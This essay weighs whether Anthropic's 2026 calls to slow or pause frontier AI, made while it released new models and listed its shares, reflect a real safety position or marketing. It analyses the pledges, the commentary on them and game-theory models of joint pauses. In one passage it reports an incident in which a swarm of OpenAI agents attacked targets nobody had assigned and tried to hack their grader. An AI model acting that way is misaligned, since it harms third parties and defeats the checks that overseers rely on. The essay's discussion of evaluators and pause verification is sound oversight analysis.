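# AI labs that call for a slowdown while releasing frontier models: safety position or marketing?

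## The charge and the dates behind it

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, a post in which Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing work on the most advanced AI. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described as more capable than any model the company had previously made generally available.

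Critics concluded that a company that keeps releasing what it wants slowed cannot mean what it says. They thought the call must serve some other purpose, and the share sale was the most obvious candidate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported for *Fortune* on 5 June that some observers suspected an attempt to stir up hype before the listing. Fable 5 was not out yet, so the complaint was at first only about money. Its release gave critics a second ground for the complaint. The pattern recurred in the autumn, when the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay asking for a slower pace, and the company released a new model ten days later and then went ahead with the listing.

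### What a frontier lab does

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier lab is a company that trains these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up computing infrastructure, overseeing the training run) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns general patterns from a vast body of data. Later stages adapt the model for use.

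Releasing a model is a separate decision from building it. A lab can keep a finished model for its own staff, open it to a few vetted organisations, or sell it to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview only to a few vetted organisations because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release to the general public. Fable 5, the public version, belongs to the same class of model but has added safeguards against hacking and against questions on sensitive biology. As Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 arrived less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

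The charge tends to treat training a model and releasing it as the same thing. In this debate, a pause means a temporary stop to training more capable models, so it would not affect a model that already exists. Anthropic had almost certainly finished most of Fable 5's training before the June post appeared. And a lab that releases nothing may still advance quickly, because its own staff can use its models. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. (Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.) The public had no access to that model. So releasing Fable 5 did not contradict the literal wording of the June post, and withholding it would not by itself have slowed Anthropic's research much. A fairer complaint than the sequence of dates is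 that a release earns money for the next training run and gives rivals something to match, which imitators see as a reason to hurry.

The worry behind the June post was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its makers finish a better model sooner, and the better model then speeds up the next round. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it thought this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. People still mostly decided which problems deserved attention. The company wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

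By September the term had a looser meaning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei used it for AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, so he could write that it was starting to happen across the industry. The June and September statements are compatible because they refer to different stages of the same process. But anyone who read only the later one could easily think the loop had closed.

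### The dates

In his September essay, Amodei asked for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) dates the essay to 12 September. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, noting that it was the company's first release since calling for pacing (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). On 26 October it published its prospectus, which sets out the company's finances and risks for investors (KJZZ, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026). Another model followed on 9 November, which The Indian Express covered as a launch just before the offering (*Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*).

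Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Amodei revealed in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay came out less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

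| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the line above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO | – | Anthropic |
| 4 June | *When AI builds itself* asks for the option to slow or pause | 3 | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | 95 | Moran |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | Anthropic |
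| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | 34 | KJZZ |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | 14 | The Indian Express |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading on Nasdaq | 10 | WPXI |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes Part 2 and discloses the training delay | 11 | Lotz |

The Indian Express called Fable 5.2 the first frontier release since the call for a slowdown, which conflicts with Anthropic's own account of Opus 5.5. The disagreement may come from different definitions of "frontier". Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and costs less to run than Opus 5, so by that description it matched the company's best public model without clearly passing it. But Anthropic also called it the new leading model on the same page. A model at that level is a frontier model in any ordinary sense of the term.

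The other is the training delay, which predates the essay that made it famous. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, traces it to the October prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that it was holding back pretraining of a new base model for more than a month. The earlier disclosure supports both sides. Anthropic did not invent the delay after the listing to improve its image, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the company first described the delay to investors as a business risk, and only later presented it to the public as an act of responsibility.

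Closeness in time proves less than the table first suggests. Anthropic released at least five large models between 9 June and 9 November (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 came between the ones listed), so on roughly a third of those days a release was coming within the next ten days. The IPO process ran from 1 June to 19 November, and any statement in those months would have come "around the listing". But Anthropic had a large say over the timing of nearly everything in the table, and could have left more time between a warning and a launch if it had wanted to. The dates establish that it kept releasing new top models throughout the months in which it was asking for a slower pace, but not why it did so.

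### Coherence and motive

"Safety position or marketing?" combines two questions. The first is about coherence, or whether Anthropic's actions fit what it claims to believe about AI and its rivals. Anyone can work on that using the public record and some reasoning, without knowing Amodei's private thoughts. The second is about marketing, and covers both why the company makes these claims and what effect they have. Motive and effect can differ. For example, a carmaker that campaigns for seat-belt laws may sell more cars as a result and still want fewer people to die.

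Proof that Anthropic did or did not contradict itself would be weak evidence of whether it is acting in good faith. A company that wanted only publicity would have good reason to keep its story consistent, and people who are really frightened of something often behave inconsistently about it.

Some commentators have treated the marketing motive and the safety case as separate questions. *Behold Mythos!*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, mentions observers who suspect that Anthropic stresses the dangers of its Mythos models to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. It still treats the split release, with a fully capable version for a few and a guarded one for the public, as reasonable on its merits. Quartz similarly described an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as a threat assessment that also reads as a positioning statement.

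### Four readings

The best statement of the view that Anthropic is sincere and coherent comes from Amodei, who is an interested party. His premise is that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI and that the risk depends on how they build it. He argues that a careful company can push rivals towards safer practice by publishing its safety methods and attracting people who care about safety, which he calls a race to the top. To have that influence, the company has to stay competitive, which means releasing models. According to the June post, a pause by one lab alone would change who leads and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Anthropic's pledge is therefore conditional. It expects that it would slow or pause if other frontier labs verifiably did so too.

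Amodei admits that the race to the top works better from the front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. He still believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says the company would stop if it came to think that nobody could build AI safely. His argument depends heavily on whether rivals copy good practice, and his main illustration is an anecdote about hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and he reports that those companies almost always take more interest in it. This is some evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals, but it doesn't show whether that influence outweighs the acceleration.

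Some critics accept that Amodei is sincere but still object to his plan. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, considers him mostly honest and a true believer, partly because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Romero still finds important flaws in the September proposal. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is more critical. It argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and one towards better safety practice, and draws its rivals into both. If the best safety practice on offer is still "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz thinks, the second race doesn't make up for the first. He also notes Amodei's concession that the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. That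 weakens the case for needing to be first, but it leaves open how far behind a lab can fall before others stop paying attention.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, reads Anthropic's call for a slowdown as strategic. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he said he did not think the June post was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. He also doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic claims, but that is a separate issue, since a company could exploit a real danger as easily as an invented one. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had made a different strategic accusation, that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they ought to restrain. Anthropic rejects that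 accusation. Critics often combine the hype theory, in which the company benefits through investors and customers, with the capture theory, in which it benefits through legislation.

Tech Trenches makes the most concrete version of the strategic argument. It argues that the June pledge binds Anthropic only if every rival does the same, so the company will never have to keep it. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date for the delayed training run or can check the new one, while the products that bring in revenue arrived on schedule. Economists would call much of this cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is sincere. Such a promise gives us no reason to think the speaker is either sincere or lying, which limits the argument.

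The remaining explanation is mixed motives, which most people probably accept. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports that the commentator Liron Shapira thinks Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried about AI, but that the company also benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on. Shapira calls this hypocritical. Albergotti, writing months before the June post, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren’t faking it". Romero is less critical of mixed motives than Shapira, and argues that a company's need to satisfy investors does not cancel its leaders' other concerns.

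Almost any conduct is consistent with mixed motives, so that reading is informative only if it specifies which motive wins when safety and profit conflict. Determining this requires costly signals, acts from which an insincere company would lose more than it gained. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz counts cases on both sides and adds that circumstances outsiders can't easily see have sometimes forced the company's decisions. A sacrifice Anthropic was forced to make would not be evidence of its motives.

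## What the statements ask for

None of the three texts asks anyone to stop training models now. In June Anthropic wanted the world to be able to pause. In September Amodei wanted capabilities to grow more slowly, and in November he repeated this and rejected a pause. Anthropic therefore did not violate its own demands when it released Fable 5 a few days after the June post, so critics who accuse it of contradicting itself need a different argument.

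### An option to pause

In the central sentence of its June post, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which would give institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) time to catch up. Favaro and Clark addressed this to no one in particular, and did not ask a government for a law or a rival for a stop date. Someone can want the option to exist without wanting anyone to use it yet.

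Much of the rest of the post explains why the option doesn't exist. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and data behind them have many other uses, and a lab that cheated could take the lead. Favaro and Clark think that even detecting a breach, which they treat as less demanding than verifying compliance, would be much harder than with other technologies. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the American–Soviet agreement that eliminated a class of missiles, as a sign that verification can work, but add that such arrangements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding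 the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* fairly describes the whole passage as a proposal for "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

The company then made a conditional pledge. If verification systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For the pledge to apply, someone has to build the systems and rivals have to submit to them. Even then, "expect" is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise, and slowing down without pausing would satisfy it. The post doesn't define which developers count as near the frontier, so a single holdout might release Anthropic from the pledge. Neither condition held on 4 June, so the pledge didn't require the company to change anything it was training or about to sell.

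Anthropic did make some unconditional commitments. It said its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would study and help build the systems that a credible pause needs. It also said that in the coming months it would bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies and publish the results. These commitments require staff time and some money, but they don't slow a training run.

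Favaro and Clark also considered a unilateral pause, which they conceded a lab such as Anthropic could begin immediately. They objected that it would change the front-runner and would not create the wider public deliberation they think is missing. Elsewhere in the post, they warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

That reasoning assumes that rivals would not follow the example, which is in tension with Amodei's idea of a race to the top, in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practice. A defender can answer that a rival gives up little by adopting a published safety method but a great deal by stopping a training run, so copying the first is little evidence that rivals would copy the second. I find that answer reasonable, but it implies that the race to the top works least well for the precautions that require the greatest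 sacrifice.

### A cost-free pledge or a cry for help

In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued from the same paragraphs that Anthropic intends to rush ahead, using the "least cautious actors" as its justification, but wants people to discuss an option it does not plan to take. He called this a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" perfectly timed for the share sale.

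Marcus is right that the post doesn't call for a pause, and the pledge required nothing of Anthropic on the day it was made. His claim that the company will probably never take the option is a prediction, which nobody can check against the text. If governments later built a working verification system and the other labs accepted it, Anthropic would have to slow down or explain in public why it had changed its mind. How much the pledge matters therefore depends on how likely those conditions are, and Marcus evidently thinks they are very unlikely.

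The campaign group PauseAI welcomed the post. Its article *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns* quotes the sentence about the option in full, but the headline and summary line present the option as a plea for a pause. Maxime Fournes, the group's chief executive, called the post "a cry for help" and asked for a global treaty that would include the United States, China and every other technologically advanced nation. He also wanted governments to revive the series of AI safety summits, the latest of which had dropped "safety" from its name.

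Fournes was more interested in the admission behind the pledge than in the pledge itself. He argued that if the lab with the most powerful model fears losing control, governments can hardly keep assuming that AI is safe. His argument is strongest if the admission went against Anthropic's interests, but Marcus says the post suited the IPO. Marcus also disputes the danger. Futurism reported that he called the post a "bait and switch" because the company had shown only faster coding under human control.

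### What the headlines reported

Other accounts besides PauseAI's left out the word "option". Futurism opened its report by saying that Anthropic was calling for a global "pause". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) said the company had called on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause. It also attributed to Anthropic a warning that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. The June post gives no such date, and its timeline marks that stage "20XX?".

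Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* paid more attention to the hedges, pointing out the qualifiers "If it were possible", "we think" and "likely". But its opening sentence describes Anthropic as urging a "unilateral slowdown", which Favaro and Clark set aside. The writer may have meant "unanimous", because the article later refers to "unilateral agreement among AI developers around the world". Scientific American gave the closest summary, that frontier companies should be ready to slow down.

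The exaggerated version of Anthropic's request helped both the company and its critics. Critics could say the request contradicted the release of Fable 5, though its actual wording did not, and Anthropic got credit for a braver request than the one it had made. Futurism also used the exaggerated version to question Anthropic's motive. Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in valuation and many people considered its models the best, so if the industry stopped now, Anthropic would stay on top. That would be a good reason for suspicion if the company had asked for an immediate stop. But the June post proposes a pause only once there is a verification system, which nobody has built, and another lab could be leading by then.

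Coverage of the autumn essays was mostly more accurate. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Amodei was not asking for a moratorium, and the headline of a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, uses "slow". In November, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) said he had not called for a full pause or ban. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) repeated the old error. Its headline says Anthropic is "halting" its next model, but the article describes a delay of at least six weeks.

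### From pausing to pacing

In his September essay, Amodei argued that extra time would be more useful for AI safety now than in early 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking frontier labs for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Amodei wrote that the idea made little sense then because nobody could say what they would do with the time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. With an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, he argued, researchers could greatly reduce the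 risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

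He called for slower progress, with companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He did not specify how much time would be adequate, but he said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The plan has three steps, each with a different addressee:

- Frontier labs would each take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
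- Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help for this, since an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break competition law.
- The United States and other democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, above all China.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes the first step in more detail. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. On the second step, Amodei did not want to wait for legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying companies "can and should voluntarily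 work together to set standards" in the meantime.

The third step of the September plan has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The pause is the most ambitious thing that Washington and Beijing might agree on. One level below it is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this to SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped nuclear missiles, and thought it just about possible. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nothing outside a data centre can measure how fast an AI is improving its successor. Favaro and Clark had raised the same difficulty in June, and Amodei conceded that companies might be able to game limits on inputs such as chips.

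Infobae's main complaint is that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to let others watch it. Slowing down would have to wait for the industry, the US government and foreign rivals, and in the meantime the company would keep training at the speed of the race, "now with witnesses". This is an accurate reading of the September text. But the June pledge lacked witnesses, and a lab can't verify a rival's pause unless someone can inspect that rival. Anthropic had made its own pause conditional on such verification, and it supplied a small part of it by admitting evaluators.

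### What Anthropic bound itself to in November

In Part 2, Amodei addressed lawmakers more than rivals and outlined five principles for a federal law. He also listed measures Anthropic was taking on its own. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers had had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. Anthropic had postponed its next training run, and Freedom Bunker adds that it was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse.

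The most precise new commitment is a waiting period. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, but it does not stop training, and researchers can keep using the previous model. Anthropic therefore gives up whatever advantage the new model would have given them in those two weeks. Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, which is more than four times as long as the voluntary one.

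Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so small that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop. After reading Part 2, he changed the 50 to 85. He then supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said would make a large difference.

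Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step", so he does not claim that it is enough. But unlike the June pledge, it applies whatever Anthropic's rivals do. By November, Marcus's phrase "cost-free" no longer fit all of Anthropic's promises, but the costs the company had accepted in writing were small compared with the danger it described.

### Can the three texts stand together?

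Anthropic and Dario Amodei became more supportive of a slowdown between January and November. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei still thought it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In June Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing if it were possible. In September Amodei called a slowdown necessary, and in November he repeated this and began to attach numbers.

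The statements about pausing are harder to reconcile. In Part 2, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is consistent with what Favaro and Clark wrote in June, when they described a pause that nobody yet had the means to verify. The difficulty is with "undesirable", because in June his company said it expected to join a verified pause. Amodei also wrote that he "continues" to hold this view, which suggests that he held it then.

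Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The danger from authoritarian states largely disappears if they join the pause and others can verify that they comply. The benefits argument applies to any pause, but a short one would only postpone the benefits. Amodei had also argued in September that extra time would greatly reduce the safety risk, and a temporary pause would also provide extra time. None of the three is a strong objection to the brief, joint, verified pause that the June post describes, but they are much better objections to an open-ended pause or one that China ignores.

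The texts are consistent if that is what Amodei meant, but he didn't say so. Mowshowitz takes the worry about authoritarian states to be about a pause by America, or by Anthropic alone, that China does not match. He wants Amodei to state plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined, and he presumes the answer is no. The September plan counts slightly against that presumption, since Amodei is unlikely to have put a full pause at the top of his ladder for negotiations with China if he thought it would be bad even with China on board. Anthropic could also keep its June pledge, as worded, by slowing down without ever pausing. I think that the positions are compatible, and that "undesirable" was a careless word, or at least an unexplained one, from the head of a company that had said it expected to pause under the right conditions.

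In a bracketed remark in Part 2, Amodei promises to stop if safe AI comes to look impossible, which amounts to a second pledge. It is stronger than the June pledge because it doesn't require rivals to act first or a verification system to exist. But the trigger is the company's own belief, which outsiders cannot observe. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei is confident that AI can be built safely, or why he expects he would notice if he were wrong and then stop.

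The wording of Anthropic's June pledge shows what the company promised and lets others hold it to that, but it doesn't show why the company made the promise. A lab equally afraid of recursive self-improvement and of being overtaken could have written the pledge word for word, and so could a lab that wanted a reputation for caution and was confident that the conditions would never be met. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy before the IPO to a proposal nowhere near strong enough. He decides to take Amodei's worries at face value because the plan has flaws either way.

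## Whether the position is consistent in theory

A company can ask for slower AI progress and still build frontier models without contradicting itself, if it has good reason to think that leaving the race would do more harm than staying in. Anthropic and OpenAI have given several such reasons since 2023. Some of them are reasons only for training powerful models, not for selling them.

### Five arguments for staying in the race

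In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Spelled out, the argument from rivals has three premises:

1. Several companies and states can build powerful AI, and they will carry on if one careful lab stops.
2. How dangerous the result is depends on how its builders work.
3. The lab is more careful than whoever would take its place.

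If all three are true, the world becomes more dangerous when the careful lab leaves. But any lab can believe it is the careful one, and if several do, they will race each other.

A version of this argument applies to states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines "AGI Racing" as the view that some actor, usually the US government, should prioritize speed to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) before anyone else. Supporters of this view would avoid rules that slow their own side and try to slow the other side. They typically assume that someone else is already racing or soon will be. The paper argues that the view faces severe problems even for someone who shares much of its supporters' outlook. Amodei accepts only half of the view. He wants to keep export controls against China, but he also wants laws that would slow his own company.

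The argument that labs must keep up with rivals mostly justifies training frontier models rather than releasing them. If the fear is that a foreign state will have stronger AI, the models have to exist, but the public doesn't need access to them. The argument justifies selling them only if customers would otherwise buy something built with less care.

Anthropic made a different case in March 2023. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company gave the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for its existence:

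1. The most serious safety problems may appear only in models near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models.
2. Researchers have to see how their methods hold up as models grow.
3. Studying a model's internals or retraining it requires having the model in-house, because access through another company's paid service isn't enough.

None of this requires customers, as Anthropic's early history shows. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and put safety research ahead of public release. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The same document does contain one argument for release, which is that a safety-minded organisation needs practice at building the latest safety research into real systems.

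The research argument also supports having a frontier model more than it supports rushing to build the next one. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If a lab still has that much to learn from its existing models, it gains less from a new one. OpenAI avoided this difficulty in September 2026 by arguing that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, so more capable models might do the alignment work themselves. But relying on this requires trusting the models before the alignment problem is solved.

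Race to the top, Amodei's third reason, is about influence:

1. Recruits, customers and journalists reward companies for visibly responsible practice.
2. Rivals copy whatever earns those rewards, and published safety methods and risk analyses improve the rules that society makes.
3. The leading company has the most pull.

Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He compares the mechanism to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works implicitly and in many places at once. That may be so, but it also makes the effect hard to check. Mowshowitz raises a doubt about the hiring story in particular. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise practice X, and the company that lost him may then overestimate how much recruits care about X. (He thinks the results are usually good anyway.)

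Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complained that the 2023 document didn't discuss whether or why other labs would pay attention to published safety work. He also complained that it didn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Amodei's account of hiring partly answers the first complaint but doesn't answer the second.

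A lab can publish safety methods without selling anything, but it needs products to influence rivals through customers and market position. The race-to-the-top argument therefore justifies releasing models, though not necessarily the best model on the market.

Then there is money. Amodei describes Anthropic's course as a middle way, showing that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". The argument underneath is simple:

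1. Frontier training and the research around it cost more than a lab can raise without customers or the prospect of them.
2. Customers pay for models they can use.
3. A lab that runs out of money loses its frontier models and its influence.

This argument justifies release directly, but the revenue is worth only as much as the research and influence it funds. The argument also has no natural limit, because a lab that must keep up with its rivals will need revenue from new products as long as those rivals keep spending more. Anthropic observed in 2023 that training the largest systems still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, and concluded there was a lot of room for growth.

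OpenAI supplied the best-known argument about release itself. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, the company reasoned roughly as follows:

1. More powerful AI is coming.
2. People, governments and economies adapt better to a series of smaller changes than to one large one.
3. Developers learn things from real use that they cannot plan for in advance.

OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond" concluded that labs should deploy successively more powerful systems to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Scott Alexander restated the point in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, writing that people can prepare better for superintelligence when change is gradual and they have concrete AIs to think about.

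The argument for gradual release assumes that labs will keep training stronger models. If a lab stopped, it would have no stronger models to surprise society with, so the argument doesn't count against a pause. OpenAI thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that labs would probably have to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments. It also said it would significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because releases were helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. OpenAI added in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

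In 2019 OpenAI temporarily withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released only a smaller one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later called this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 had already followed the philosophy of gradual deployment. If he is right, a lab can hold a model back for months and still be following the argument for gradual deployment. The Decoder also points out that learning from products in use fits well with OpenAI's commercial strategy.

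The research argument explains why Anthropic trained Fable 5, but not why it sold the model in June 2026, five days after asking for the option to pause. To explain the sale, the company has to rely on the arguments about influence, revenue or gradual adaptation. Selling a version with added safeguards fits the gradual adaptation argument reasonably well.

### A game with two labs

Anthropic has pledged to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same, and a simple game shows when such a pledge is believable. In the game, two labs each choose between pausing and racing, with illustrative payoffs that count both profit and safety.

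| Payoff to a lab | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 4 | 1 |
| It races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

The pledge's credibility depends on what a lab gets by racing alone. If it gets 3, compared with 4 when both labs pause, 2 when both race and 1 when it pauses alone, the pledge is credible, because a lab whose rival has paused does better by pausing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, so two labs that both prefer a joint pause can keep racing because neither is confident that the other will pause. If a lab thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, the expected value of pausing is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and that of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pausing is better only when *p* is above one half.

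If a lone racer gets 5, each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs would sincerely prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but both would break the pause once it began. In this case, a pledge will hold only with verification and a penalty larger than the 1 that a lab gains by cheating. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be larger than 2.

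The penalty could be the other lab's return to racing. If the game repeats and each lab threatens to race forever after a breach, a lab that cheats gets 5 for one round and 2 in every later round, while a lab that keeps the pause gets 4 every round. Keeping the pause is then the better choice for any lab that values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Slow detection weakens the threat. A lab that values each round at 80% of the one before would keep the pause if its rival took four rounds to notice cheating, but would break it if the rival took five.

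In a June post, Anthropic worried about hidden training runs and about a cheater taking the lead. Those worries fit the view that a lab gets a payoff of 5 if it races while the others pause. But Anthropic would then face the same temptation, so outsiders would need to verify its pause as much as anyone else's. Infobae criticized Amodei's plan but called the logic coherent.

### Which game are the labs in?

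At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and model two profit-seeking firms whose technology could cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

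When the risk is low compared with the profit from further development, a firm in the model keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. So a lab's beliefs about danger should constrain what it says about pledges. If Amodei thinks a race could plausibly end in catastrophe, he should prefer a joint pause to winning, and Anthropic should find its own pledge easy to keep. A lab that privately thought the danger was small would face the prisoner's dilemma and might make the same pledge anyway.

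Conditional pledges also have a weakness in the model. When firms need time to learn whether a rival has stopped, each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has. "We will if the others verifiably do" is a promise to stop second, and if every lab makes it, one of them still has to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm gives up less by waiting for confirmation. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough. An agreement under which all the labs stop at once, which is closer to the idea in the June post, would avoid the problem if someone could arrange it.

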